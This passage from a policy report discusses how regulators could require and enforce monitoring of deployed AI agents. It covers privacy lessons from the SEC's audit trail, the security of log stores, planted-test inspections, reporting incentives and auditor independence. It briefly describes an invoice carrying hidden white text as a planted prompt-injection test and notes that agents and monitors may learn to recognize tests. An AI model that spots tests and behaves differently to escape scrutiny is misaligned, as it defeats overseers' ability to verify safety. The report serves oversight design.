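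SIFMA (2025), which represents securities firms, also objected on security grounds, calling the database "a ripe target for cyber criminals". The SEC had originally wanted it to include customers' names, addresses, birth dates and Social Security numbers. According to WatersTechnology's *SEC attorney defends personal information in the Cat*, an SEC adviser argued that regulators needed personal data for detailed analysis and to spot financial crime. In 2020 the SEC let brokers leave out Social Security numbers, and from 2025 it stopped requiring almost all the other personal details.

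| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | Brokers may stop reporting most US individuals' names, addresses and birth years |
| September 2025 | The SEC relaxes processing deadlines and storage rules |
| January 2026 | The SEC ends reporting of these details for all customers and requires the operator to delete the old ones |
| March 2026 | The SEC approves further cuts, including deletion of data older than three years |
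| November 2026 | The SEC proposes to take over the database and pay for it with money from Congress |

The savings came mostly from processing and storing less data. The SEC's March decision, *Order Approving an Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2026), puts the savings from removing names and addresses at only $7 million to $9 million a year. regalert.today's *SEC Approves Amendment to NMS Plan to Further Reduce Costs* (2026) reports that the March cuts save $50 million to $70 million compared with the 2025 budget. Before those cuts, the 2026 budget was about $156 million, almost three times the original estimate.

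### What remains after the names are gone

The database still attaches a code to each customer, so regulators can follow one person's trades across brokers. They must ask a broker to learn who the person is. To create the code, the broker runs the customer's Social Security number through a hash function, and the database's operator then converts the result into a second code.

The Financial Information Forum, an industry group, objected that there are only a billion possible Social Security numbers. Someone who stole the first set of codes could run every number through the same function and look for matches, which an ordinary computer can do in minutes. The exchanges replied that they keep these codes in an isolated system that very few people can enter, and that the database couldn't recognize a returning customer without them. Neither point makes a stolen code harder to reverse, but the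 SEC accepted the reply in its January decision, *Order Approving an Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2026).

The same weakness affects agents' logs. A company can delete a long email and keep its fingerprint, because nobody can guess the entire text. But it is easy to recover a phone number or patient number from its fingerprint by trying every possible number. A rule should require companies to mix a secret key into the fingerprints of such short values and store the key separately from the logs.

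SIFMA also objected that once a regulator knows whose customer code it is looking at, it can follow that person's trades indefinitely, including trades unrelated to the original inquiry. The SEC answered that restrictions on access and records of searches guard against misuse. The American Securities Association, another industry group, wants to replace the codes with each broker's own account numbers, according to Chief Investment Officer's *Consolidated Audit Trail Concept Release Elicits Strong Industry Support*. That would protect investors better, but it would hide the spoofer who uses two brokers. The SEC is right that the database would lose much of its value with that change.

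Civil liberties groups object to the collection itself. The New Civil Liberties Alliance sued in 2024, arguing that the government can't take everyone's trading records without suspicion and search them later. It says that this violates the Fourth and Fifth Amendments, and that the First Amendment protects people's choices about which companies to invest in. The group's *NCLA to Federal Court* (2026) says the SEC had already obtained two six-month pauses in the case and was asking for a third. Industry opponents have had more success with a narrower challenge to the SEC's order on how to divide the database's costs. A federal appeals court threw out the order in 2025, and opponents have since challenged its replacement.

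The November proposal would make the SEC directly accountable for costs, but brokers would still report substantially the same data. The American Securities Association welcomed the proposal, according to *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs* (Randall, 2026). *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (Legis1, 2026) reports that several large firms and exchanges had supported public funding and that comments are open until January 25, 2027. The proposal does not resolve the constitutional objection, which becomes somewhat stronger if the government owns the database.

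A regulator of AI agents would have a weaker case for such a database. Agent records lack the standard format of stock orders and can reveal more intimate details, like the email to the clinic. Even for stock orders, the SEC decided, after years of defending the collection of names, that the benefit no longer justified the risk. A rule on agents should start without central collection and require the regulator to justify each kind of data it seeks.

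### Protecting the log store

Keeping logs at each company avoids one enormous target but creates thousands of smaller ones, many with weaker security. Agents' logs attract thieves because they can contain passwords, access keys and private messages. In January 2025 the security firm Wiz found that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had left a database open to the internet. It contained more than a million lines of logs, including chat histories and secret keys.

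A year later, Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, made a similar mistake. Its misconfigured database leaked 1.5 million access tokens, tens of thousands of email addresses, and private messages between agents, as Csernatoni and Pawlak describe. An access token works much like a password, so a thief could use one to act as the agent. About 17,000 people operated the accounts, an average of nearly 90 agents each, which would have made it hard to tell whether an agent or an impostor had written a message.

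Insiders are a risk too. An SEC employee opened enforcement files from home without authorization and let her adult son see them, and he posted a screenshot on X, according to InvestmentNews' *Sensitive-data lapse at SEC intensifies calls to strip CAT* (2026). The files were not part of the audit trail, but the audit trail must support at least 3,000 simultaneous users. A rule that limits only outsiders' access would not prevent this kind of breach.

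A log store should have separate logins, encryption and a record of every search, including searches by managers. The logging software should remove passwords and keys before it saves anything, leaving a label such as "bank key 3" so that an investigator can still tell which key an agent used.

### What each remedy costs in detection

Five remedies can reduce the exposure further, at different costs in detection.

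| Remedy | What it protects | What detection loses |
|---|---|---|
| The company keeps the logs, not the regulator | The government has no central file on everyone | Nobody sees attacks spread across many companies |
| Software redacts personal data at capture | Stolen logs reveal less | Redaction may remove evidence |
| The company deletes logs early unless an alert fires | Old messages disappear | Evidence of harm that the monitor missed disappears too |
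| Software reviews traces before people do | Staff read few private messages | People don't see what the software fails to flag |
| Outsiders need a warrant or an audit | Police and regulators can't browse | Outside investigations start later |

The first remedy weakens detection relatively little, because a provider already sees the same trick used against many customers. Companies can also share specific warning signs, such as a thief's account number or a copy of a doctored invoice, without sharing whole traces. An attack that uses several providers' agents would still be harder to spot.

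Redaction can do more damage. If the furniture maker's software blanked out bank account numbers, nobody could see that the timber supplier's account had changed. Replacing each number with a consistent code would keep the change visible. Redaction software also makes mistakes. If the clinic's mail contained 1,000 names a day and the software found 98% of them, 20 names a day would remain in the log. The best compromise is to let the monitor read the full text as the agent works and redact only the stored copy. This wouldn't weaken live detection, although it might hinder a later investigation.

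Early deletion is the most tempting remedy, but it is also the most dangerous for investigators because it destroys the traces that the monitor wrongly considered harmless. A rule could let companies delete the full text of messages after 90 days but require them to keep the bare record of each action for the full year. Under this rule, the furniture maker would still have had the doctored invoice when it discovered the theft, but Anthropic would have lost the full text of the incident that took it seven months to find.

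Having software review traces first protects privacy well when alerts are rare. In the earlier example of a million sessions a day, only about 28 reached a person after a second automated review. Critics can reply that software reading everyone's messages is still surveillance, and that a company can easily change what the software searches for. Under EU law, automated reading counts as processing personal data. The company should therefore record every change to what the monitor looks for and let staff representatives see those records. People also need to check the monitor by reading a small random sample of unflagged traces, preferably with names removed.

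Requiring a warrant or an audit doesn't weaken a company's own monitoring, but it slows outsiders' access to the records. US brokers have 10 business days to answer requests through the older system for trading records, and a similar delay would be too long to stop an agent that is still active. An emergency exception could cover that case, with a judge reviewing it afterwards. US law may require some independent check anyway. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that let police inspect hotel guest registers on demand, because hotels had no chance to object before a neutral decision-maker.

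Companies can fairly complain that a mandate forces them to hold data they would rather delete, then leaves them liable if someone steals it. The clinic already has the patient's email and medical record, so the trace mostly duplicates information it holds, but a second copy makes that information easier to steal. The rule should reduce penalties for a company that suffers a theft despite following the security and deletion requirements, but not for one that kept the full text for years just in case.

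None of the five remedies prevents the clinic from using the traces against its own staff. The manager could learn from receptionists' corrections who works slowly, stays late or disagrees with the agent. The rule should forbid employers from using monitoring data in performance reviews, and allow its use in discipline only when an investigation of an alert finds serious misconduct. This restriction could benefit employers too, although they will object that they paid for the data. A receptionist who expects the manager to count every correction may stop correcting the agent, and the clinic would lose one of its best chances to catch a mistake before the patient reads it.

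## Checking compliance and penalizing failure

A monitoring duty is hard to enforce because an inspector can check documents and software far more easily than whether anyone is paying attention. A clinic can show that it bought monitoring software, wrote a policy and assigned someone to read the alerts, but none of this proves that the person reads them.

In 2017, undercover government testers tried to get past security at US airports, which had scanners, written procedures and trained screeners. The screeners, equipment or procedures failed more than half the time, according to *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports* (Kerley and Cook, 2017). Their source said a failure rate of 80% was "in the ballpark". An inspector who checked only the equipment and training records might have approved the same checkpoints.

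The wording of a duty can make the problem worse. As FERC summarizes it, the grid standard requires utilities to "implement process(es)", so an auditor looks mainly for a process rather than results.

### Documents, traces and planted tests

An inspector can read a company's documents, examine a sample of its traces, or plant test events and see whether the company catches them.

| Method | What an inspector can establish | What an inspector will probably miss |
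|---|---|---|
| Document review | The company's policies, staffing, list of agents and own test results | False or outdated documents |
| Sampled traces | Whether the logs are complete and how staff handled past alerts | Rare harmful events |
| Planted tests | Whether the monitor and the staff catch a known event, and how fast they act | Harms that nobody thought to plant |

Document review is the cheapest way to check compliance, but AI is making documents weaker evidence. Pearl (2026), in *AI Can (Mostly) Solve Cyber Regulatory Harmonization and Efficiency*, argues that AI can do much of the work of complying with cybersecurity rules. That saves careful companies money, but it also lets a careless company produce convincing policies in an afternoon.

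Sampled traces are harder to fake, provided the inspector chooses them. A company could leave awkward tasks out of its own list, so the inspector should start from an outside record, such as a bank statement, and ask for the trace behind each payment. But a random sample will rarely contain a harmful event.

Alerts that staff have already closed make a better sample. If a reviewer closed 300 alerts in an hour, each one got an average of 12 seconds. In *Sanctions systems and controls in our firms* (2026), Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) reports a similar problem at a bank that processed wages for work on ships linked to people under sanctions. The bank's written procedure was adequate, but analysts under pressure to meet internal targets skipped a mandatory step for suspicious cases.

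The FCA also tests the software that firms use to check customers and payments against the official sanctions list. It gives firms a set of artificial names to run through the software. UK Finance, an industry group, says the regulator adopted this method because meetings and document reviews were hard to carry out at scale.

The FCA could hardly have judged from ordinary results whether the screening software worked. Among firms that reported automated or repeated screening, 95% had found no sanctioned customer since 2022, but a firm with broken software would have reported the same result as a firm with no such customers.

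When a planted name exactly matched the list, 90% of alerts identified the right party, and the share dropped to 75% when the spelling varied slightly. These are shares of alerts, so they don't measure how many planted names raised no alert. The faults the FCA found are more useful. Some systems ignored one-word names by default, and others failed silently when a name was too long. Several firms had to ask their vendor to explain these faults.

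### Catching 51 out of 60

Suppose a rule requires companies to catch 90% of a certain kind of harmful event. An inspector plants 60 of them at one company, which catches 51, or 85%. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives the range of true rates that fit this result:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the observed rate of 0.85, *n* is the number of events, 60, and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The range runs from about 74% to 92%, so the test can't show whether the company meets the requirement. A company that truly catches 90% of events would score 85% or lower about one time in seven, and one that truly catches only 80% would score 85% or higher about one time in five.

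A larger test narrows the range but costs more. The table assumes that a specialist needs five hours to design, plant and score each event, at $100 an hour.

| Events planted | Events caught | 95% interval | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 51 | 74% to 92% | $30,000 |
| 140 | 119 | 78% to 90% | $70,000 |
| 600 | 510 | 82% to 88% | $300,000 |

With 140 events, the top of the range falls just below 90%, so the inspector could conclude that the company had failed. But a company whose true rate is 85% might get lucky and score higher. To have an 80% chance of failing it, the inspector would need about 320 events, which would cost $160,000 and take one specialist most of a year. Reusing events would be cheaper, but an inspector would learn little about other tricks from 320 slight variations on one.

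Few regulators could afford large tests for every company, but small tests are good at finding monitors that barely work. A monitor that catches 90% of events would catch five or fewer out of ten planted events less than once in 500 inspections. An inspector could therefore plant ten events at each company for $5,000 and save the large tests for doubtful results and dangerous agents. Where a fixed rule in the software should catch every case, such as every payment to a recently changed bank account, a single miss shows a violation.

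The inspector also has to count the company's false alarms during the test, and the test should run until someone stops the agent.

### Making planted events realistic and safe

A planted test overstates performance if the staff recognize it. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019) used about 15,600 results to compare covert tests run by local airport staff with the same tests run by headquarters staff. At passenger checkpoints, the local testers consistently recorded higher detection rates. One screener told GAO that colleagues often knew a test was under way because the testers always used the same bag. At another airport, the official in charge of the tests stood at the checkpoint during them.

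AI monitors and agents may also learn to recognize tests, so inspectors should base test events on real incidents, vary the details and spread them over ordinary working weeks. The FCA has tried something similar with artificial data on money laundering. A-Team Insight, a trade publication, reports that the planted patterns were neither too obvious nor too obscure, and that only firms taking part in the trials may use the data. FCA (2026) lists balancing realism with privacy among the project's challenges. A regulator would face the same difficulty if it created fake patient emails by altering real ones.

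For the furniture maker, an inspector could send an invoice with white text giving the number of a bank account the regulator controls. If every check fails, the regulator receives the money and returns it. At the clinic, the inspector should invent a patient so that no real patient loses an appointment. No test should use working malware or interact with an outsider's system.

Before the test, the inspector should give a sealed list of the events to someone outside the team being tested. Without that list, an employee caught misusing an agent could claim to have been testing the monitor. The person holding the list can also call off the test.

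Some EU financial firms must already let skilled testers attack their live systems, usually at least every three years. Authorities select these firms under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025. The people defending the systems don't know about the test, but a small control team does and can halt it.

An organization can find a weakness and not fix it. Between 2015 and September 2018, the US airport security agency's inspectors submitted nine weaknesses to a process meant to resolve them. GAO found that the agency had formally resolved none of them through that process, and that it took up to seven months to decide which office should start work. A rule should set a deadline for repairs and require a second test afterwards.

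### Why a company might prefer not to look

A company that monitors its agents more closely finds more events for which it may be liable. Suppose a company's agents cause ten harmful events a year, and a regulator fines it €20,000 for each one that is discovered. Outsiders notice two of the ten on their own. A monitor would cost €30,000 a year and find nine of the ten.

| Rule | Yearly cost of not looking | Yearly cost of looking |
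|---|---|---|
| The same fine however an event comes to light | €40,000 | €214,000 |
| No fine for events the company promptly reports | €40,000 | €34,000 |
| The same, plus €200,000 for companies caught not looking | €60,000 | €34,000 |

Under the first rule, the company saves €174,000 a year by not monitoring its agents. Waiving the fine for prompt reports makes monitoring €6,000 cheaper than not monitoring, but not monitoring would be cheaper if the monitor cost more than €36,000 a year. Under the third rule, if an inspector has a one in ten chance of catching a company that doesn't monitor, the expected cost of not monitoring rises by €20,000.

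The figures leave out the harm that monitoring prevents, so the incentive not to look is strongest when outsiders would suffer that harm.

### Evidence on protecting people who report

Danish aviation provides the best before-and-after evidence of how reporting rules affect the number of reports. In 1997 a freedom of information law forced the aviation authority to disclose the contents of its safety reports. In 1998 it received half as many reports as in 1996, according to Christensen's *Learning from Incidents* (2007). In 2001 parliament made reporting compulsory, prohibited the authority from disclosing reports and barred prosecutions based on them. Flight safety reports then rose by more than 75%, according to Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003).

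The rise doesn't prove that protection works, because the 2001 law introduced a legal duty to report at the same time. The earlier fall is better evidence, since it followed the loss of confidentiality. Reporting also fell in the Netherlands after prosecutors took three air traffic controllers to court over a near-collision at Amsterdam's airport in 1998. Controllers' incident reports dropped by 50%, according to Moxon, writing for the aviation news service FlightGlobal.

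Denmark also made good use of its reports, which showed that aircraft were entering runways by mistake, mainly in leisure flying and at one airport with a complicated layout. The authority ran a safety campaign, and according to Christensen, reported cases in private aviation fell from 52 in 2003 to 9 in 2006. Pilots may have grown tired of reporting them, but the authority still received about 3,700 reports of all kinds in an average year.

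The US went further by having NASA, which can't punish pilots, collect their voluntary reports. NASA's system has received more than 2.3 million reports in 50 years, according to the agency's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

Most of this evidence concerns individuals, who may lose a license or their freedom by admitting a mistake. A rule on AI agents should likewise protect a receptionist who reports a misbehaving agent. Protecting a company is riskier because it can profit from the behavior it reports.

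Southwest Airlines shows how a company can exploit this kind of protection. In March 2007 it discovered that it had missed required crack inspections on some of its aircraft, and it told its inspector at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) the next day. The inspector didn't ground the planes and encouraged the airline to use a disclosure program that would let it avoid a penalty. According to DOT OIG, the Transportation Department's inspector general, Southwest flew the planes another 1,451 times over nine days, carrying an estimated 145,000 passengers. The FAA later found that its office overseeing Southwest had also wrongly accepted other events into a disclosure program, including two accidents in 2019.

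In cybersecurity, companies that fear lawsuits learn less from their own computer break-ins. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023) interviewed more than 60 lawyers, investigators, insurers, regulators and others who deal with break-ins. They found that lawyers often tell investigators not to recommend improvements, and increasingly tell them not to write a final report, because a victim's lawyer might obtain it.

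But legal protection alone doesn't make companies share what they know. A 2015 US law protected companies that monitored their own systems or shared warning signs in good faith (Mayer Brown, 2025). Yet participation in the government's automated sharing system fell from 304 organizations in 2020 to 135 in 2022, partly because the agency running it had no plan for recruiting participants, according to The Record. By 2024, a single company was supplying 89% of the warning signs in the public collection, according to the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general (DHS OIG). The law's protection is also about to expire, since a stopgap keeps it in place only until December 11, 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026).

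The evidence supports protecting a company from fines only for events that it finds, stops and reports on time. It should lose that protection if it lets the agent continue, as Southwest let its planes keep flying. The rule should set a reporting deadline, because British financial firms took an average of 116 days in 2025 to report a possible sanctions breach after identifying it, according to the FCA. The deadline for serious incidents, 72 hours from the first alert, would work here too.

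The penalty for failing to monitor AI agents should be larger than the fines a company could expect for the problems monitoring would have revealed. An inspector can prove this failure more easily than a missed attack, by showing that an agent had no monitor or that alerts went unread for weeks.

In lawsuits, the law should protect the report but leave the logs available to people who were harmed. A 2022 US law on cyber incidents takes this approach, but its reporting duty isn't yet in force because the rule that would put it into effect was still awaiting White House review in November (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). Schwarcz and colleagues likewise propose keeping investigations confidential while requiring companies to disclose specific evidence. If a court could not see the logs, an outsider whose money an agent had misdirected might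 have no way to prove it.

### Fines, licenses, contracts, insurance and lawsuits

A regulator's fine is only one way to penalize a company that fails to monitor its agents.

| Route | Who applies the pressure | Advantage | Limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fines | A regulator or a court | Can reach every company the rule covers | A large company may treat a small fine as a business expense |
| Conditions on a license or approval | The authority that grants it | Can restrict a business before anyone gets hurt | Most companies that use agents need no license |
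| Government purchasing | Agencies that buy products and services | Can start without a new law | Affects only suppliers |
| Insurance | Insurers | Can charge careless companies more | Insurers depend on what customers tell them |
| Negligence claims | People who suffered harm | Compensates them | Takes years and requires evidence |

License conditions can influence a company more than fines. After TD Bank pleaded guilty, a US regulator also limited how large its American banks could grow, which a fine would not have done. But regulators can't use license conditions against a business that needs no license, such as a furniture maker that uses an AI agent to pay its bills.

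Purchasing terms, such as those in the Stop Rogue AI Act, carry a stronger penalty than they seem to. Under the False Claims Act, a supplier that lies to the US government about meeting a contract's terms may owe three times the government's loss. Employees can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money. In 2022 the rocket maker Aerojet Rocketdyne paid $9 million to settle a former employee's claims that it had misrepresented its cybersecurity. Employees know whether anyone reads the monitoring alerts, which is hard to tell from outside, so rewarding them for speaking up partly solves that problem.

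An insurer can make a policy conditional on monitoring but often relies on a questionnaire to check it. In 2022 Travelers sued International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer, saying it had overstated its use of an important login protection. Travelers learned this only after hackers broke in, and the two sides agreed to cancel the policy. Results from planted tests would give insurers much better evidence than a questionnaire.

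A negligence claim can succeed even when no regulation requires monitoring. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held a tugboat company liable for cargo lost in a storm because its boats lacked working radios that would have picked up the weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court ruled that a whole industry could be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. Someone harmed by an AI agent could similarly argue that the organization using it was negligent in not monitoring it. The argument would be stronger once monitors were cheap and common, and stronger still if a statute required them.

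### Who could enforce a rule today

No US agency can enforce a general duty to monitor agents, because no such duty exists, but some agencies could use their existing rules. Bank examiners, the SEC and FINRA can ask how financial firms supervise their agents, FERC and NERC can inspect utilities, and the health department can check access to patient records. The Federal Trade Commission can sue a company that falsely tells customers it monitors its agents. CAISI has people who know how to test AI models, but it has no power to compel a deployer to cooperate.

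In the EU, national authorities will enforce the AI Act's monitoring duties for high-risk systems once those duties begin in December 2027. A deployer that neglects them could be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover. For small companies, the limit is the lower of the two. The Act requires countries to give these authorities staff who understand AI, data protection and cybersecurity, but many governments missed even the August 2025 deadline for naming the authorities. The AI Office in Brussels is better placed to examine large providers than to inspect individual deployers such as clinics.

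Rules that require testing before release are much easier to police than rules that require monitoring in use. A few large providers do most of the relevant tests and document the results, and a regulator with access to the model can repeat them. An inspector checking how a clinic monitors its AI agent can't rerun a working day, so they have to reconstruct it from logs or plant a test, which works only if the staff behave as usual.

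Suppose a monitoring rule covers 10,000 deployers and each inspection takes ten working days. Inspecting each deployer once every three years would require about 150 inspectors. Nine inspectors could together spend 200 working days a year on each of ten providers. The FCA, an experienced regulator with a large staff, has assessed sanctions controls at just over 150 firms since February 2022.

The inspectors would also need a rare combination of skills. They would have to read traces, design convincing attacks, interpret small samples and know what normal work looks like in the field. An inspector who has never worked in health care may not notice that an agent booked an urgent patient three months late.

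Supervision by sector is the most practical way to find such people. Health inspectors already know how clinics work and could share a central team of AI specialists, which might be part of CAISI in the US or the AI Office in the EU. The central team could test popular monitoring products once, and sector inspectors would then only check that each company had connected its agents and set sensible limits. Oversight of companies outside any supervised sector would mostly depend on hard limits, insurance and random small tests.

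### Auditors and whom they work for

Private auditors could add capacity, but they have a reason to be lenient. The company being audited usually chooses and pays its auditor, so it can hire someone else the next year if it dislikes the result.

In the Indian state of Gujarat, private auditors who measured pollution at industrial plants often reported levels just below the legal limit when the true levels were higher. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a remedy on a randomly chosen group of plants. They assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. According to results published in 2013, these auditors were about 80% less likely than those under the usual system to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants they audited reduced their pollution.

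Companies should pay into a common fund for audits of their AI agents, the regulator should assign the auditors, and government inspectors should repeat a random share of the planted tests. This is more reliable than asking auditors to promise independence. Companies would lose some control over who sees their systems, so auditors would need the same security and confidentiality duties as the companies.

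Auditors should also have no stake in the monitor they are testing. A company that sells monitoring software has a reason to pass its own customers and fail its competitors' customers, and a consultant who designed a clinic's monitoring last year is unlikely to report that it doesn't work. The US Defense Department's cybersecurity certification program bars assessors from judging contractors they recently helped prepare. Excluding auditors with a stake will shrink the qualified pool at first, because many people who understand agent monitoring work for companies that sell it.
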